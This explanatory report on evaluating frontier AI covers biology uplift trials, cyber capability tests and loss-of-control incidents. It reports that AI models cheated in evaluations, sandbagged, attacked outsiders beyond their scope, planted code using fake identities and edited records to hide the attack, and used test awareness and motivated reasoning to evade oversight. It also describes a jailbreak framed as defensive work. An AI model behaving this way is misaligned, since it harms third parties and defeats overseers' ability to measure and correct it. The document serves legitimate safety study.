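Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance. But it uses far more of the data than a comparison of the nine completions. The best single guess for mid-2025 models is a modest benefit, though the interval includes a small reduction in success.

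UK AISI also reports from its own laboratory studies that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. These findings can't establish uplift without success rates for a comparison group, because some novices might have succeeded using only the internet. The link between use and success may also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and do better work. In Hong's trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

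### What a 5% success rate leaves open

If the models in Hong's trial had really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people in the AI group would have been expected to finish. With five completions in the internet group, ten would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in the researchers' statistical test, which required 13. The researchers could easily have reported a real doubling as "no significant difference".

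A doubling could still fit with fewer completions in the AI group, because the internet group's five completions may have been partly luck. If the true rates were 4% for the internet group and 8% for the AI group, the expected numbers would be about three and six, but the internet group would still have more completions in roughly one trial in ten.

The researchers estimated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need at least 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and each person would need weeks in a laboratory.

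The trial was a weaker test than the researchers had planned. Before it began, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been enough. They separately surveyed experts and experienced forecasters, who expected 12% and 27%. That forecast implies that models multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval, so the trial can't rule out a relative effect of that size. It does give strong evidence against the 27% forecast for the AI group, because a true success rate that high would almost never produce only four completions among 77 people.

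Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if "large" means a tripling, but the data don't show that the models were useless.

Relative effects matter because they multiply across the steps of an attack. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera assumes an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and concludes that help with some steps does little when the others stay hard. But if a model helped with all seven and raised each chance to 71%, a factor of 1.42, the chance of completing them all would rise from 0.8% to 9%. Hong and colleagues' model gives a factor of only 1.32 for the core sequence, so this calculation probably overstates the gain, but a modest average effect per task could still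 produce a larger effect on the whole attack.

### Why exam scores and laboratory results diverge

One explanation is tacit skill, the know-how that people learn by doing a task and find hard to put into words. An exam can test whether someone knows what contaminated cells look like, but not whether they can keep cells free of contamination for three weeks. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they learned things from watching someone do the work that they could not learn from text.

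The trial also contains evidence against relying on this barrier. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The cell culture result gives this argument some support, but very few people completed the whole sequence.

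Bad advice also explains part of the gap. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have caught these errors. Novices who used the models lost some faith in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

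In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, followed this up by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of the 60 succeeded.

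The success rate in the lab may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% implied by the original count (12 of 56). If everyone who requested materials had received the right advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. This estimate is on the high side, because the 29 who found a workable approach despite poor advice were probably more able than the rest. Even so, the reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that a lack of hands-on skill held the AI group back. It attributes some of the failures to the models' advice, and models improve much faster than novices' manual skills.

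Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models were much less reliable when people wrote poor prompts. Future trials could therefore find more uplift, and people may also use the models better. Participants had only four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse pictures of their work. That is realistic for a casual user, but a determined attacker would have time to learn and could use software that adds specialist tools to a model.

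Other features of the trial made its tasks easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and they split the procedure into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one product through every step. Participants also did not have to hide their work. Greater uplift in a repeat of this trial would therefore be evidence about laboratory skill, but not about the ability to acquire or release a dangerous agent.

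As of November 2026, nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The best laboratory evidence comes from a trial that ended on 22 August 2025, and its participants did most of their work with models that the developers have since replaced several times.

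## Cyber attack capability

A cyber attack takes place on computers, so a model with the right tools can do the work itself. This lets testers watch it attempt something much closer to the real harm than in a biology trial, where a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Most published tests therefore give the model a target and no human partner.

Cyber offence means breaking into computer systems without permission, or using that access to steal, change or destroy something. It takes several abilities. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how it is set up. The attacker then needs an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never intended. Not every flaw can be exploited. A working exploit usually gives access to only one machine, and the attacker still has to get through the network to the target, such as a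 payroll database or the controls of a pumping station.

A model can be good at one cyber attack skill and poor at another. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 test networks built from publicly known vulnerabilities. Models often gained a first foothold in these networks but failed to extend the attack. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability also separates the skills, since a model can meet it either by developing exploits or by carrying out whole attacks.

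### Why the same skill serves defenders

A model that finds vulnerabilities for an attacker can also find them for security staff, who can fix them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own cloud platform. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, describes several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that Astra found in widely used products. Irregular is reporting them to the makers.

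The amount of harm also depends on who gets a model's findings first and how quickly users install fixes, so a capability score alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in a popular program. If the maker gets the list first and users install the fixes within a week, the program ends up safer than before. If criminals get the list first, or a hospital takes six months to install the fixes, the same flaws put people in danger. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the order of access matters so much.

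Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to test a server for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the user owns it. OpenAI expects Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

The standard test comes from a game that security professionals play. Testers set up a computer system with a weakness and hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, where the model should be able to read it only by exploiting the weakness. They give the model a command line and a token limit, and tell it to find the flag. A program compares the model's answer with the real flag. Because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, the testers run each task several times and average the results.

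UK AISI sorts its tasks into four levels. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines them by the experience a person would need. The easiest tasks require a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of experience in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

Models solved just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards. These percentages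 are less precise than they look because the 70-task version of the suite, which AISI uses for historical comparisons, has only eight expert tasks. Solving one more would raise a model's score at that level by 12.5 points.

Ordinary capture-the-flag tasks help the model by guaranteeing that there is a weakness to find. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite removes this help by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no prepared route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

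| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not very accurate predictions, since Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones. The overall rise from 15% to 38% doesn't depend on the labels, so it better measures how much Astra improved.

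Tests on real software can still use unrealistic conditions. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own expert-led assessment, however, Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer itself. One finding doesn't refute the other, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed measure.

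Old flaws make poor test material because published solutions can end up in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

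### Time horizons and how testers fit them

A model's success rate depends on which tasks the testers wrote. To get a figure with a clearer meaning, testers estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, not the time the model takes.

UK AISI begins by giving every task a human completion time. It has timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the others. It then runs the model on all of them and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the curve is

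ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b controls how steeply success falls with each doubling in length. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures.

On this curve, a hypothetical model with an h of five hours and a b of 0.6 has a 93% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, 80% at a one-hour task, 50% at a five-hour task and 23% at a 20-hour task. Its 50% horizon is five hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, so two accurate headlines about the same model could report horizons that differ fivefold.

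AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person and still be completed by the model with 80% reliability, using at most 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This figure applies only to tasks like those tested, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

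To measure progress, UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which multiplies them by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. This estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's separate data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of UK AISI's tasks.

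Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. UK AISI considers it unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, and its tasks can't show which. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. The procedure needs failures to find where success drops off. Without them, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one several times longer.

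### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can connect many steps into one attack. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers record whether the model finishes and how many steps it completes, so a run that fails near the end gets partial credit.

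In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. UK AISI later tested a newer saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, although UK AISI first reported 2 of 10.

The newer Mythos checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint failed on this range, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

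With only ten attempts each, chance alone could produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 about a quarter of the time, even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones". The result on "Cooling Tower" makes it more likely that the improvement is real. As with a biological attack, small gains on each step multiply. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and 98.4% to finish in 6 of 10.

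A stalled run is also hard to interpret because, as UK AISI points out, the model may lack the hacking skill for the step where it stopped, or it may have the skill but lose track of a long plan. The distinction matters for predicting what the model will do next year, since a better scaffold might quickly solve the planning problem.

As of late November 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no cyber range or time-horizon results for GPT-6 Astra. The nearest evidence comes from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. UK AISI uses different scenarios, so these figures can't be compared with its results for Mythos Preview.

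### What the ranges omit

UK AISI says its ranges are easier to attack than real networks because nobody is defending them, they lack common defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a well-run company, an alarm might lead someone to end the attack by disconnecting the machine and resetting every password.

The missing penalty matters because failed attempts cost so little. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If each failure had a 50% chance of shutting the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 46%, even with unlimited attempts. The 50% is an invented figure, and nobody can measure the real one until ranges include defenders.

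Irregular's shorter tasks offer some evidence on this point. Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52% in evasion, the ability that a defended network would test most severely. Sol had scored 51%, so evasion hardly improved while other abilities rose sharply. The suite has only 22 tasks across all these areas, so these results are weak evidence at most.

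Many possible victims have no active defenders either. A dental practice with one part-time technician resembles "The Last Ones" more closely than a bank does. UK AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access. UK AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

The tests can also understate the danger, because the model usually works alone in them. An experienced criminal could complete the step where the model gets stuck and then let it continue. A trial comparing attackers with and without a model would measure the uplift it gives them, as the biology trials do for novices in a laboratory.

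### Cheating

A model can submit a correct flag without having hacked the target. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined had sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cyber evaluations. The institute defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

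GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The lowest rate was 7.8%, for Mythos Preview. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with a model's capability. UK AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats.

An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded and counted as honest successes, they would have added at most 14 percentage points to its success rate. UK AISI used another language model to find the attempts and treats its counts as a lower bound, so there may have been more. Staff also read the transcripts behind the institute's published results and know of no successful cheating in them, though they may have failed to recognise some.

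Questioning a model about cheating is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. When asked about their cheating, models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. Time horizon estimates are especially vulnerable to undetected cheating, because missing it on just one or two of the six longest tasks would change the top of the curve. UK AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

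Some shortcuts do damage outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber range runs, which is a loss-of-control problem.

### Computing budgets

Limits on tokens bias scores downwards, and even 50 million tokens is not enough to show the full ability of the best models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They measured how quickly each model's score was rising over the last doubling of tokens before the 50 million limit. All ten were still gaining at a rate of more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, the researchers' cut-off for a plateau.

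On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early in the attack, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had few steps left to complete when it levelled off.

A low token limit made more sense when testers first adopted it. The UK AI Security Institute explains that older models often got lost in long tasks, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Newer models use the extra tokens much better. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The institute also found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit holds back the strongest models most.

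The token limit also affects the measured speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to about three, although the two estimates don't cover the same period. UK AISI keeps the lower limit for its main series because, without it, the latest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated.

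The right token budget depends on the attacker. The published time horizons assume 2.5 million tokens per task, which cost about $2 at $85 per 100 million. That is implausibly little for a criminal gang to spend, and even less plausible for a state. Results at a low budget are still informative about casual misuse, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve across budgets.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. A low score on a future model will therefore need more checking, though these tests don't show that Astra underperforms deliberately when unprompted.

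### Attacks that people have carried out with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

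The campaign resembled a cyber range exercise in that a model carried out long sequences of steps with little help. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, a weakness that capture-the-flag scores don't reflect. In a test, the program that checks the flag rejects such claims immediately, but the attackers had to find the errors themselves. They had also persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security company, which shows how hard it is for a safeguard to distinguish defensive work from an attack.

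The share of work done by the model doesn't measure uplift, because a state's hackers could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many. The model may mainly have let them attack more targets with fewer people. The attack might also fall outside the part of California's definition that covers cyber attacks "without meaningful human oversight", because people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

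Criminals have used models as well. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attackers exploited weak passwords rather than new flaws, and generally moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones.

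These cases support UK AISI's cautious reading of its range results. The criminals gained most from speed and scale, against victims with poor defences, and did not need to find zero-days, an ability the newest tests measure. They also used models much weaker than Mythos Preview or Astra, so the cases can't show what attackers would do with those models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This counts against the idea that releasing such a model leads to disaster within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller attacks or the longer term. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards that may have stopped some misuse. Investigations also take time. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account two months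 later.

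## Loss of control and automated AI research

Loss of control covers harm that a model causes by going beyond what its operator allowed. Nobody asked for this harm, whereas a criminal or a government wanted the break-ins that Anthropic and Amazon described. Testers therefore need to know how a model behaves when it has a choice, as well as what it can do.

### Losing control and having a control incident

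The EU code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Both definitions describe a condition that could last a long time, and it might be hard to say when it began.

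On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task's scope or the operator's means of keeping humans in charge. Such an event is smaller than a full loss of control and easier to date. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that a "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies' full term is "SI control incident" because an executive order requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence",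 as ExecutiveGov explains. The term doesn't imply that the agents are cleverer than people.

An operator can have a control incident without losing control in the EU's sense. If an agent attacks someone else's server and a technician shuts it down a minute later, people could still stop it. It is hard to claim that they could reliably stop it if nobody notices the attack for three months.

In a control incident, unlike misuse, nobody instructed the model to take the action. The US agencies count an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker, so they don't count prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that the agent will read, as a control incident. OpenAI's safeguard planning for GPT-6 Astra also treated malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe cyber harm.

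Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control. A model that invents a court case does its assigned job badly, whereas an agent in a control incident may do the job well by forbidden means. In material for a May 2026 workshop, NIST listed "reward hacking" (getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend) as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and flattery. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST has since planned a separate document for capable agents that act outside their task, and possibly another for misuse and malfunction.

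A dangerous capability alone isn't enough for loss of control, because a model that could hack into a hospital's systems but does so only when asked creates a risk of misuse.

### An agent that attacks a bystander to do its task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

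Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse. It does look like reward hacking, since OpenAI gave the agents a score to pursue and they pursued it too literally. One could argue that this makes the attack a malfunction, but the cause of the behaviour doesn't settle what kind of event it was. An agent that edits a scoring file inside its own test environment is also reward hacking and harms nobody outside, whereas these agents overrode a limit that protected other people. The US definition covers this regardless of motive, which seems right to me, since the victim's loss is the same whether an agent seeks power or a higher score.

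It is less obvious which actions count as instructed. A few weeks later, agents in a UK AI Security Institute test also attacked outsiders. OpenAI, one of whose models was involved, explains that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. A human security tester hired to attack one bank would know not to attack the bank next door. The agencies' definition covers such cases because it includes implicit limits. A model that breaks an implicit limit may still have misunderstood what was allowed, and the institute's study of cheating found that models often described their shortcuts as allowed.

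Anthropic reports four incidents of a different kind, in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. In an evaluation partner's environment, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. If an agent attacks only what its operator has described as a simulation, the operator has made the error, but an agent that finds good evidence that the target is real and continues anyway has also gone beyond its instructions. Investigators can tell these cases apart only by reading what the agent saw and did.

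Counts of incidents therefore vary by source. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at a security company, reports roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. The writer counts more than 80 incidents and estimates that about half reached an outside party.

### Tests of self-replication

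If an agent copied itself onto machines outside its operator's control, shutting down the original would not stop it. UK AISI tests the component skills of such an escape separately. Between 2023 and 2025, success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60%, according to Transformer. The institute ran the tests in controlled environments and judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because models struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

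A model could average 60% on the component tests and still have no chance of escaping if it always failed to obtain a machine, so the average is not a probability of escape. The model would also need its own parameters. An agent normally sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and holds no copy of it, so it would have to steal the parameters in a separate and probably difficult break-in. An agent that could not steal them might still run other copies of itself through stolen accounts, but the developer could cut off those accounts.

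UK AISI published these results in December 2025, and models have since become much better at breaking into networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run. This weakens the earlier judgement that models would struggle to get access to new machines, but it doesn't show that they could keep that access or that they would try.

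### Simulated chances to misbehave

To measure propensity, testers give a model a harmless task and an opportunity to do something harmful, and count how often it takes the opportunity. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on simulations in which agents could carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, though the institute gave it a smaller set of tests.

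In the runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission before attacking, Astra often did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

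Because the original instructions could be considered vague, UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Vague instructions may explain part of the 29.2%, but they can't explain those runs. The institute had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, so the figure would overstate how often an attack succeeds in ordinary use.

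OpenAI reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when all its behaviour tests are combined. Both findings can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that supply-chain attacks make up one in 50 of a company's test situations. If the newer model misbehaves in 29% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall rate is about 1.6%. An older model with rates of 6% and 3% would average about 3.1%. The newer model would be better on average but much worse in the situation where misbehaviour does the most damage. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorised scope well enough.

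In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers gave four Claude models, including Mythos Preview, research tasks with a realistic opportunity to secretly undermine the work. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. The researchers also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way in the record they were given. This can expose a tendency that rarely appears when a model starts a task from the beginning, but it can't show how often the model would start the sabotage itself.

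A model that does nothing wrong in testing may still misbehave on rare occasions. If it does nothing wrong in n independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, so a company running a million similar tasks could see 10,000 acts of sabotage. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

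### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them and badly elsewhere, either because it intends to deceive or because training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests.

If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate *r* in the others, testers will record a misbehaviour rate of (1 − *a*) × *r*. A model that recognises 80% of its tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest scores 2%. In real work, if it never suspected a test, it would misbehave 10% of the time, five times the measured rate. If it recognises every test, it scores zero whatever *r* is, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the misbehaviour.

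Hiding a test from a model is hard. In April 2026, the institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who a human operator was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI calls reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming". But searching the text will miss any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Six days after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

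Simulation awareness can also make a test overstate the risk. A model that believes its victims are fictional may attack them when it would have left real people alone, just as nonviolent people shoot characters in video games. UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain results, which could make the 29.2% too high or too low. The institute concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that the model could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

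### The incident at UK AISI

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, eventually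 set off a security alert. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how prone each model is to such actions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages on the software platform GitHub offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, although some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

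The agent's written reasoning doesn't make clear whether it thought the attack was real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Mythos 5 first ruled out a method because it would cause real-world harm, then wavered on whether it was in a simulation. It finally wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

In October, UK AISI and Anthropic published analyses of possible reasons for the attacks. UK AISI restarted the model from a summary of its earlier actions, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. Whenever it misjudged whether a target was real, it concluded that the target was simulated,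 which let it continue. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning. This pattern is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it sincerely believed nobody could get hurt.

One weakness of that evidence is that a replay is itself a test, and a model that recognised it as one would have had good reason to doubt the edited summary. The institute acknowledges that models may act differently if they suspect a simulation, and that written reasoning alone can't show exactly what caused an action.

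Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed a transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. At that point the model had already failed at easier routes and was close to attacking, a situation most runs never reach. The 83% is therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how often Mythos 5 would attack. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a later Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5.

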